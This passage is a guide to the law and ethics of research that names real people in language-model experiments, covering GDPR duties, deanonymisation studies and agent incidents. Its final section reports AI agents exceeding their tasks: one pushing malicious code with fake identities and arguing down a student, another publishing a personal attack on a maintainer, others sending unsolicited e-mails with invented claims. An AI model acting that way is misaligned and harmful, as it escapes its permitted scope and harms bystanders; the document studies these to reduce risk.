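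A prompt is personal data if it identifies someone. Żatuchin's prompts contained no names, because the study tested which people the models would mention. Zhong and colleagues' prompts identified people by name, employer and e-mail address. Leaving out the name would not always prevent identification, since "the president of Germany" also identifies one person.

Personal data in stored answers is easier to overlook. Most of the people the models named were not on Żatuchin's list, so saving the answers created records about many others. A false statement about someone is still personal data, and so is a score that researchers calculate for a named person.

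Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data remain personal for anyone who holds the key. For anyone else, whether the data are personal depends on whether they could work out who the people are. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*.

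Żatuchin replaced names with codes in the public dataset and considers it free of personal data. A regulator might doubt this, because the paper prints all 120 questions and one person accounts for 21.9% of the times that models named someone on the list. Anyone who asked models the same questions might be able to guess who that person is.

### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This is usually an organisation rather than the individual researcher, but a researcher with no affiliation can be a controller too. In Żatuchin's study, the controller was Rankfor.AI, the Estonian company that ran it.

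Two universities that design a study together will probably be joint controllers, even if only one of them handles the names. They must agree which of them will carry out each data protection duty, and a named person can enforce their rights against either. Funding a study or advising on it does not by itself make someone a controller.

A company that runs a model for researchers may be a "processor", which handles data only on the controller's instructions. If the company also uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. Researchers should therefore check the contract and choose a service that does not train on their prompts.

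### Six signs of genuine research

The GDPR gives research some privileges, including a possible exemption from notifying people individually. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) list six signs of genuine research, to prevent companies from claiming these privileges for ordinary market analysis. If a project shows all six, the controller can presume it qualifies. Otherwise, the controller has to justify calling it research.

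| Sign of genuine research | Żatuchin's study |
|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Repeated every question five times and set the rule for inclusion on the list in advance |
| Adherence to ethical standards | Followed Estonia's code of conduct for research integrity, but had no ethics review |
| Verifiability and transparency | Published the questions, the aggregate data and the code that detects names |
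| Autonomy and independence | Doubtful, because the author has a commercial interest in the company that paid for the work |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes, and the EDPB allows a commercial aim as well |
| Potential to add to scientific knowledge | Yes, since earlier work mostly covered companies, scholars and public figures |

Rankfor.AI sells services that measure and improve how visible its clients are to AI models. Żatuchin acknowledges that "an individual-visibility gap is what such a product exists to close". The company would benefit from a finding that models overlook most professionals, which the list of 939 seemed to provide.

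Żatuchin based the main result on a method that detects names in the answers without consulting the list, and found that models name individuals fairly often. Żatuchin also rejected the study's earlier claim that people become visible through their employer's website, though the claim would have made a good sales argument.

In the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up that studies bias with a university, passes an ethics review and publishes the results is doing research, while a retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing is not. Żatuchin's study is closer to the start-up's and probably counts as research, but it had neither a university partner nor an ethics review, so a controller would have to justify treating such a study as research.

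These guidelines are still a draft. The board adopted them on 15 April 2026 and invited comments until 25 June (EDPB, 2026). A search in early December found no final version, although the board had completed other guidelines that autumn. The draft is good evidence of how regulators read the law, but courts can disagree even with a final version.

### Choosing a legal basis

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, and three matter most here. Researchers can rely on consent if they recruit volunteers, but a consent form that satisfies an ethics committee may not meet the GDPR's conditions. Public universities often rely on a national law that gives them the task of doing research. Companies and independent researchers who have not asked for consent usually need to rely on legitimate interest.

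The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest set out a test with three conditions, all of which the controller must meet:

1. The controller, or someone else, has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The controller needs the personal data to pursue it, because no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

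The board adopted the final version of these guidelines on 10 November 2026. The lawyer Wery (2026) writes in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that this version is softer than the board's earlier position but still ambiguous in places.

Żatuchin's study meets the first condition fairly easily. Whether models name individual professionals affects how those people find customers. Under the EDPB's draft on research, even commercial research can be a legitimate interest, and controllers can give research considerable weight in the final balancing test.

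Necessity is harder to show. Żatuchin argues that a study of whether models name real people cannot use invented ones. This is true of the models' answers but less obviously true of the list of names, and the main result did not depend on that list. The best defence is that Żatuchin could not have known this beforehand, and that the list later helped to measure how many names the detection method missed. A regulator could still ask why the company needed 939 people for that measurement, or why it should keep their names until 2028.

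Żatuchin counts two facts in the study's favour. The professionals or their employers had published the information so that clients would find them, and nobody made any decision about them as a result of the study. However, the professionals did not know about the study and could not object beforehand, and its results concern their visibility at work. On balance, Żatuchin concludes that the company's interest prevails as long as the safeguards are in place.

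This conclusion is reasonable, but the timing is a problem. The EDPB expects controllers to complete the test before they start using the data. Żatuchin reports completing it before publication, and one of the facts used in the test, that models named only 26 of the 939, was a result of the experiment itself. A researcher can avoid this criticism by writing a one-page assessment before collecting any names and updating it afterwards.

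### Sensitive facts and accusations

Sensitive facts about people, such as their political opinions, health or sexual orientation, need a further justification, even when they are inferred from other data. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. The EDPB applies it to political scientists who study opinions politicians have expressed on social media or in the press. The audit of 984 politicians could probably use their party affiliations on the same basis.

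The exception covers only facts that people have made public themselves. A person who posts about one illness has not made the rest of their medical history public, and a photograph posted by a friend doesn't count as the person's own disclosure. Żatuchin's study avoided the issue by collecting no sensitive facts.

The GDPR also restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which private researchers may use only if a law authorises it. It is unclear how this rule applies to an invented accusation in a prompt. A team that wants to test a model with a made-up bribery charge against a real person therefore has another reason to use a fictional person instead.

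### Telling people whose data came from elsewhere

When researchers get personal data about someone from another source, Article 14 of the GDPR requires them to tell that person. The notice must explain, among other things, who is using the data and why, where it came from, how long it will be kept, and how to object. Researchers normally have at most a month, so Żatuchin's deadline was 24 August 2026.

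Rankfor.AI published a notice on its website instead of writing to the people on the list. It relied on a research exception that applies when informing people individually would take disproportionate effort. Żatuchin calls this the weakest part of the legal assessment and admits that the exception is "contestable", because 939 is a small number of people to inform and the data were only days old.

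The EDPB's draft supports those doubts. Under the draft, controllers should interpret the exceptions narrowly. Its examples of disproportionate effort include a nationwide patient register with many outdated addresses, and data more than ten years old. A recently compiled list of 939 people with active LinkedIn profiles is very different from both examples.

Żatuchin's strongest argument is that the company had no contact details, and that collecting 939 e-mail addresses would have meant gathering more personal data than the study needed. But the company did have a link to each person's profile. In one of the EDPB's examples, researchers who study public social media profiles notify the users through the platform and let them object. Żatuchin could have tried the same on LinkedIn, although the site limits messages to strangers.

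As a rough estimate, notifying everyone would have taken about 78 hours, or two weeks' work, if each message took three minutes and one person in ten sent a reply that took 20 minutes to handle. That would be a nuisance for a small company, but it is hard to call disproportionate. A regulator could well decide that the exception did not apply to the list.

Researchers can also skip individual notice if it would seriously impair the study, for instance by changing how people behave. The EDPB allows such covert research only where it is strictly necessary. Żatuchin could not have relied on this exception, because all 2,400 calls were finished on the day the data were collected and a message in August would have come too late to affect any answer.

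The case for an exception is much stronger for people who appear only in the stored answers, because the company had no profile links for them and some of the "names" were firms or people in another country. A public notice is probably enough for these people. It would reach more of them if professional associations or trade magazines also carried it, since few estate agents are likely to visit the website of an AI measurement company.

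### Objections and requests for erasure

When a study relies on legitimate interest or a public task, a person can object to it for reasons related to their own situation. The researchers must then stop using that person's data unless they have compelling grounds to continue or the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends the second exception to private research whose aims coincide with a public interest, but interprets "necessary" strictly.

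People may also ask researchers to erase their data. Researchers can refuse if erasing it would probably make the study impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person from a list of 939 would rarely change the study, but a study solely about Amanda Askell could not continue without her data.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a software developer who has changed his first name asks researchers to delete a record of his earlier work under the old one. The researchers may still refuse, because they are studying the software's history and need to know who wrote what.

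Rankfor.AI goes beyond this minimum. It promises to honour every objection or erasure request, remove the person from both the list and the stored answers, and correct any published totals that change. But this promise does little for people who have never heard of the study, so the missing notices are more serious than a paperwork breach.

### Research safeguards

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research, and Article 89 requires safeguards in return. Researchers should use anonymous data where they can, coded data where they can't, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. In an experiment on names, the prompt may have to include the name, but the person who analyses the results usually doesn't need it, so the team can replace names with codes as soon as the answers arrive.

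Żatuchin's safeguards are mostly good. The company collected only four facts about each person and no email addresses or phone numbers. It keeps the list in a private file under one named custodian, separate from the results, and will delete the list by 31 July 2028 unless a new assessment justifies keeping it. The paper names nobody, and the company's data protection officer approved the legal assessment before Żatuchin submitted the paper.

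The study most obviously lacked outside oversight. Estonian law requires ethics committee review only for research that uses sensitive data without consent, so Żatuchin did not need it. But the EDPB suggests independent review as a safeguard, and it would have been especially useful here because the company had something to sell.

Under the draft, publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only if the person has consented or in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians. A table of scores for heads of government fits this guidance better than one for AI researchers.

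### Sending names to a model company

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, and many leading models run on American companies' servers. A European team can send data to an American company that has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, or use standard contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The team should record which arrangement applies to each company and mention the transfer in its notice.

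Żatuchin's published assessment does not cover transfers, but the design made them a smaller problem. The four companies received questions without names, and separate software compared the list with the answers afterwards. An experiment on how a model treats a named user can't leave the names out. The team can still avoid a transfer by running an open-weight model on its own computers in Europe, if the research question does not depend on a particular commercial model.

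### The exemption for academic expression

Researchers may also be able to justify using names under Article 85 of the GDPR. It requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to create exemptions where necessary for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression. Żatuchin did not rely on Article 85.

Exemptions for academic expression vary by country. Sweden's data protection act exempts journalism and academic expression from most of the GDPR's duties, including the duty to tell people their data is being used. Ireland's act lifts a duty only where complying with it would be incompatible with those purposes. Estonia's act allows people to use personal data without consent for academic expression, particularly by publishing it, if this does not excessively damage the rights of the person the data is about.

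When national exemptions differ, the law of the controller's country applies. Rankfor.AI would therefore follow Estonian law even for the people on its list who live in Ireland. But Estonian law mentions consent rather than notice, so it is uncertain whether it would exempt the company from notifying them.

The exemption also fits an article about what a chatbot says of a minister better than it fits storing a list for two years. Researchers who want to use it should check national law first, because a university project may not count as academic expression.

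### American law and public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law that would cover a study like Żatuchin's. About 20 states have passed broad privacy laws, but these typically exclude publicly available information. California's law, for example, excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. This exclusion would probably cover a public LinkedIn profile.

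Many researchers fall outside these laws. California's law applies to for-profit businesses that are large or trade heavily in personal data, so it does not bind a non-profit organisation such as Transluce. Virginia's law does not protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, which would exclude estate agents listed in a study by their profession.

Under these laws, an American team that compiled the same list of Americans would probably not have had to notify them or give them a right to object. This is the largest practical difference from Europe. State laws on defamation or the commercial use of someone's name could still apply.

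An American team that names Europeans may have to follow the GDPR, which applies to organisations outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Following a European's posts for months to update a prompt might count as monitoring, but typing that person's name into a prompt once probably does not.

### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main changes to data protection took effect in February 2026. The law now defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. Żatuchin's study would meet this definition more easily than it would meet the EDPB's six signs.

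British researchers still need a legal basis and must inform people. Whether informing them would take disproportionate effort depends partly on how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place, so researchers with a new list of 939 people would face much the same difficulty. The research privileges do not apply if the work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. A separate exemption covers academic publication if the controller reasonably believes that publishing is in the public interest and that applying the usual rule would be incompatible with publishing.

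The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. One change would add a definition of scientific research. In *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, Wyber (2026) writes that no EU law has such a definition in its operative provisions, and expects the new one to influence copyright law too. More than 130 civil society organisations and unions have called the wider package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted.

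The proposal was not yet law at the end of November 2026. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, Science Europe welcomes the idea of a definition and the changes that EU governments have suggested. It asks for further changes before negotiations begin. It wants the definition to depend on a project's methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation. This would help researchers who only want to check whether someone else's result holds up.

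The Commission's text would also let researchers who collect data directly from people skip notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort. Researchers who get names from other sources already have that exception, and the proposal would not make it easier to use for a list like Żatuchin's.

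## Tests of whether a model can infer who someone is

In most experiments on named people, the researchers supply the name. In a test of identity inference, the model does.

### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote them. Claude named Piper as the most likely author. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reports that it also recognised her writing in a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and her college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT recognised her writing in only two of the five texts.

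A test like this proves nothing if the model can find the user's name somewhere else. Piper sensibly tested Claude with its memory switched off, and she got the same result on a friend's computer and through the API, which lets software use the model without the chat app. One reader who tried to repeat the test found that Claude kept guessing writers listed in the reader's settings, and named Piper only after the reader deleted the list. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which Claude Code quoted the account holder's e-mail address while working out who wrote a text.

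Piper mostly used her own writing. The progress report discussed a student's work, and she says the student read and approved the article. With permission, she also tested some Discord channel messages by a close friend who has little writing online. Claude didn't name the friend, but it guessed two of the friend's own close friends in the same channel, one of them Piper. When Piper tried another friend's writing, Claude attributed it to yet another friend. She doesn't say whether the writer agreed to that test. She couldn't have asked the people Claude wrongly named, because she didn't know in advance who they would be.

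### Famous writers and everyone else

Other bloggers soon repeated the test on themselves, with mixed results. One reported that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified the author of three unpublished passages, but that none identified the author of four college application drafts from 2003. Another found that Claude succeeded only when the topic revealed the author.

Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the danger is mostly limited to well-known writers. On this view, Claude attributed a friend's messages to Piper because she is the best-known writer in a group of people with similar styles. Mills has posted online for over ten years, but Claude could not name Mills even from a full blog post that accidentally included the blog's title.

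Later results only partly support this argument. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, on stories published after its training data ended. It correctly named the author for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and for 100% of stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. On Reddit, it gave the right username for 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and for 69% of comments by people with over 500 posts. The risk therefore falls mainly on prolific writers, but they need not be famous. Many of these Reddit users are probably known only by a pseudonym, and only to other people who discuss programming.

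### Guessing traits from Reddit posts

Models could infer facts about writers well before they could reliably name them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guesses were right 85.5% of the time. In one example from the paper, it worked out that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city.

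The researchers counted GPT-4's answer as right when it matched their own label. To make the labels, they spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could infer, then kept only the labels they were fairly certain of. They did not ask the Reddit users whether the labels were correct. If a researcher and GPT-4 both wrongly assumed that a nurse was a woman, the test would have counted GPT-4's answer as right.

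The team did the labelling itself to keep personal data away from contractors, and published 525 synthetic examples instead of the real profiles. But the models' owners necessarily received many of the comments, and the team gave four AI companies access to its data when it warned them about the findings. Removing obvious clues would have protected the writers only partly, since GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55% after a commercial tool deleted place names and other details.

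Self-reported traits make better labels. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted*, asked models to infer race from the names of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters, whose official records include their self-reported race. Among voters in the four main categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. It left older Black voters unlabelled disproportionately often. A trait study should therefore report a model's accuracy along with how often, and for whom, it gives no answer.

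### Linking accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the real name behind a pseudonymous account. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an agent that could search the web.

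The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 226 of its 251 identifications were correct, a precision of 90%.

Nobody lost their anonymity in this test, because everyone in it had already published their name next to their posts. But such people probably write less cautiously than people who are hiding their identity, so recall may be lower for truly anonymous accounts.

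In another test, the researchers avoided real names. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them, and had models match the parts among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the system matched about a third of the users. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study, and the team released neither its code nor its processed data.

Desai and colleagues gave models much less information, just one text with no web search or list of candidates. Their largest set contained 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for about 5%.

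The researchers knew the answers because one of them had been the conference's programme co-chair. With an ethics board's approval, he ran this part alone, sent the companies only the text of the reviews, and scored the answers locally. The paper quotes none of the reviews and gives only overall results. These are strong safeguards, but the companies still received thousands of correct names, because their own models produced them. The companies had no key to check the names against, but when Fable stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

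### Identifying real people to show that it is possible

Some researchers have identified people who had not revealed their identities. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to trace 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. The model rated a seventh match just as highly, but Li could not confirm it, probably because the paper was still under review. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules.

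Li contacted Anthropic the day after it released the data and suggested withdrawing the interviews, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But under the script for the general workforce interviews, participants were told that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they had good reason to expect the redaction to protect their privacy.

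Li's test was justifiable because it exposed a current danger that Anthropic could still have reduced. Repeating it is harder to justify. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the same scientists' interviews and believed they had identified nine people. Two further guesses were wrong. They admit they could not fully verify these matches, and their other tests had already provided better evidence.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. This linked real names to searches that can concern illness, debt or family crises. The researchers withheld the details, but they now knew who the people were.

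Two other tests in the same paper carried much less risk. In one, models matched a few film ratings, with errors added, to one of 1,000 anonymous Netflix records. The right answer was a record number rather than a name, and GPT-5 found it 79% of the time from only two ratings. In the other, the researchers made pairs of records with matching clues. Claude 4.5 linked the records to a person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task did not ask it to identify anyone. The AOL test showed that such methods work on messy real data, but one or two confirmed cases would have shown this nearly as well as ten.

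### The law on inferred facts

Even false statements about someone are personal data under the GDPR, so a model's wrong guess that a particular woman wrote an angry review is personal data too. It is less clear whether an unsigned text is personal data before anyone guesses the author. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered a similar question in a case about a failed Spanish bank. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court said in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* explains that whether the coded comments were also personal data for Deloitte depended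 on whether it had means of identifying the authors that it was reasonably likely to use. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that its definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

The Court was not considering models that recognise authors. Still, if anyone with a subscription to such a model can identify who wrote half the reviews in a set, it is hard to call those reviews anonymous, even when the person holding them doesn't have the key. The argument is much weaker for a writer who has published nothing. Whether a text counts as personal data may therefore depend on how much its author has written elsewhere, and could change when a company releases a better model.

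Under the ruling, the SRB had to tell people that it would share their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Likewise, researchers who hold the key linking texts to their authors can't skip telling those authors which AI company will receive the texts just because the company doesn't know who they are.

The stricter rules for sensitive facts also cover facts that can be inferred. A Lithuanian law required some declarations of private interests to be published online, including those of people who ran publicly funded organisations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Teisingumo Teismo sprendimas byloje C-184/20* (2022) reports that publishing them online broke EU law. One problem was that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data cover any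 personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes the Court as saying it is enough that someone could work out the fact "by means of an intellectual operation". Researchers ask a model to do much the same thing when they test what it can infer about a person.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the restrictions apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, so they cover wrong guesses too. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* lists this among the later rulings. A European team that asks a model to guess an identifiable stranger's religion therefore needs explicit consent or another exception, such as one for research under national law. If a model adds such a guess when asked only about someone's city, the safest response is to delete it.

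California's privacy law also covers inferences, but more narrowly. It treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public information. People have the right to limit a business's use of their sensitive information only when the business uses it to infer characteristics, whereas European protections don't depend on that purpose.

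### Safer ways to run the test

A study can often measure what models infer without identifying a stranger. The table compares five designs.

| Design | How the researchers know the answer | Who may still be exposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own text | They wrote it | People the model names by mistake | Covers very few writers |
| Volunteers' text | The volunteers confirm it | The volunteers and anyone they mention | Volunteers may have less to hide |
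| Accounts whose owners give their names | The owners posted the link | Few people, if the data stay private | The owners are probably easier to identify |
| One account split in two | Both parts come from it | Nobody by name | The parts are more alike than two separate accounts |
| Synthetic profiles | The researchers wrote the facts | Almost nobody | Cannot show whether a model recognises a real author |

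Synthetic profiles are usually the best choice for testing trait inference. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced over 7,800 comments that models wrote while playing invented Reddit users. Human judges could barely tell these comments from real ones, and testing 18 models on them led to the same conclusions as testing on real data. Staab and colleagues had no such dataset in 2023, but a team repeating their study now would need a good reason to use strangers' posts.

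Volunteers are better for studying how people feel about being profiled. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users judged what a model inferred from their own conversations. They could correct inferences whose accuracy an outside labeller could only guess. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked participants what a model could infer from synthetic texts, which kept their own private information out of the study.

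Volunteers can also help test whether models recognise authors. Four of Desai's team and two PhD students contributed 398 of their own confidential reviews and meta-reviews (summaries of other people's reviews). Fable identified the writer of 56%, almost the same share as in the much larger ICML set. But six people are too few to show how widely this result applies. Among the standard reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 66% of those by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four.

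Before volunteers agree to take part, researchers could ask the model to rate how familiar it is with each person's name. Desai and colleagues found that this rating predicts quite well whose writing a model will recognise, so researchers could use it to warn the people most at risk. Researchers should also explain that a text no model can attribute today may be easy to attribute in a year, which is a good reason not to publish the texts.

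Studies that use any of these designs should also report only aggregate results, such as percentages. Aggregate reporting can't replace the designs, because it keeps names from readers but not from the researchers or the company that runs the model.

### The harm of a wrong name

A correct identification can get a whistleblower fired or help an abuser find someone, and a wrong one can bring the same retaliation on a person who wrote nothing. In 2013, Reddit users working without AI wrongly identified a missing student as one of the Boston Marathon bombers, and his family received abusive messages before the police identified the real suspects. A model can now produce an equally plausible suspect in seconds.

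People can rarely prove they did not write something, especially if the real author stays silent. Wrong guesses may also be believable, because models tend to choose someone from the right field or circle of friends. A researcher who received a harsh anonymous review may already suspect the person the model names.

The reasons a model gives for naming someone can make matters worse. Piper found some of Claude's explanations absurd even when it named the right author. In the ICML study, public evidence supported 95.9% of the claims that could be checked in four models' explanations. But someone may work on the topic and use British spelling without having written the review.

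Forgery is another danger. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users. For 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user.

Even an accurate system can produce mostly wrong names if the real author is rarely among the people it considers. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula:

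precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, the system names the right person with probability T and a wrong one with probability F. When the right person is absent, it names someone with probability N. Suppose T is 60%, F is 4% and N is 5%. If π is 100%, 94% of the names it gives are correct. This falls to 55% when π is 10%, and to 11% when π is 1%.

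A careful user can reduce these errors by accepting only the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could keep 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct match, but it would find only 9% of the people who could be found. Someone angry about a review is unlikely to be so careful, and may not use the best model. Fable named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek.

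Researchers should therefore count wrong names separately from refusals, and avoid keeping the names. A scoring program can compare each answer with the answer key and save only "right", "wrong" or "no answer". Fable failed to name the right reviewer for about 6,700 of the ICML reviews, and most of those answers presumably named some other real researcher, whose name nobody needs to keep.

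## Keeping a model's actions away from the people named

If a model in a text-only test names the wrong author, the mistake stays in the researchers' files and the AI company's records. An agent with internet access can look a person up, write to them or publish something about them before any researcher reads its output. Agents have done all of these since December 2025, and they seem to have chosen the people on their own.

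### The student who questioned the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents hacking challenges on simulated networks to find out how dangerous the agents could be. In July 2026, it ran one of these evaluations 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

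In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of the challenge, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) describes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code.

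Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student, had found the project while looking for work to add to his portfolio. He warned publicly that the code was malicious. Two accounts belonging to the agent replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He held firm, and the maintainer rejected the code. Demir learned that he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI contacted him.

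AISI found no evidence that anyone came to real-world harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases. Demir still lost time and doubted his own judgment, and the fake accounts contradicted him in public on a site where he was trying to impress employers. These harms were minor, but nobody had asked him to accept them.

### How AISI responded

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

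Staff then examined all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. AISI also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models.

Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI informed GitHub, the website that hosts the project. The two organisations worked together to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other people affected. AISI did not identify Demir in the report, but he later told his story to Reuters under his own name.

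The investigation found several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt implied that the agent could not solve it by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt would probably not have been enough.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

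### A thank-you note and a personal attack

An agent can bother people without hacking anything. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, which gives agents their own computers, e-mail accounts and open-ended goals, and shows their work online. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found an e-mail address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and about six minutes later sent him six paragraphs of thanks. Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

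*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs these events from the project's own logs. The logs show that the agent had also written to two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, in the half hour before it wrote to Pike. The e-mail to Pike was polite and disclosed that an AI had written it. Willison objects that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

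AI Village had already had a warning. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that its agents had tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors or invented claims, and some said the charity Heifer International had validated a tool it had turned down. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied to Willison that the team should probably have told the agents to stop then, although he thought the e-mails had wasted very little time.

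The second case did more damage. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved that task for human beginners. The agent looked up personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that an AI had fabricated them.

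The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project "a social experiment". The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, and to have usually answered the agent's questions about how to respond with "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh cannot verify this. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent.

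Whichever is true, the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote.

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding what the experiment is meant to measure and turning off any access the model doesn't need for that. The table lists suggested levels of access for different research questions.

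| What the researchers want to know | Access the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Whether its answers change with the user's name | None |
| Whether it looks up the person | Saved copies of selected web pages |
| Whether it would write to the person | A mail tool that records messages and never sends them |
| How it handles a reply | The same tool, with replies written by the researchers |
| How real people respond to it | Volunteers who have agreed to receive messages |

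Many studies belong in the first row. Zhong and colleagues mostly used a coding agent, but their tasks required only written answers and needed no web or e-mail access.

The mail tool in the third row should report that the agent's message has been sent, so that the agent carries on as it normally would. An attempt to e-mail Amanda Askell would show what the agent was willing to do, whether or not the message arrived. An agent could also post on a forum or fill in a contact form, so it is safer to block all outgoing traffic and then permit only the connections the experiment requires.

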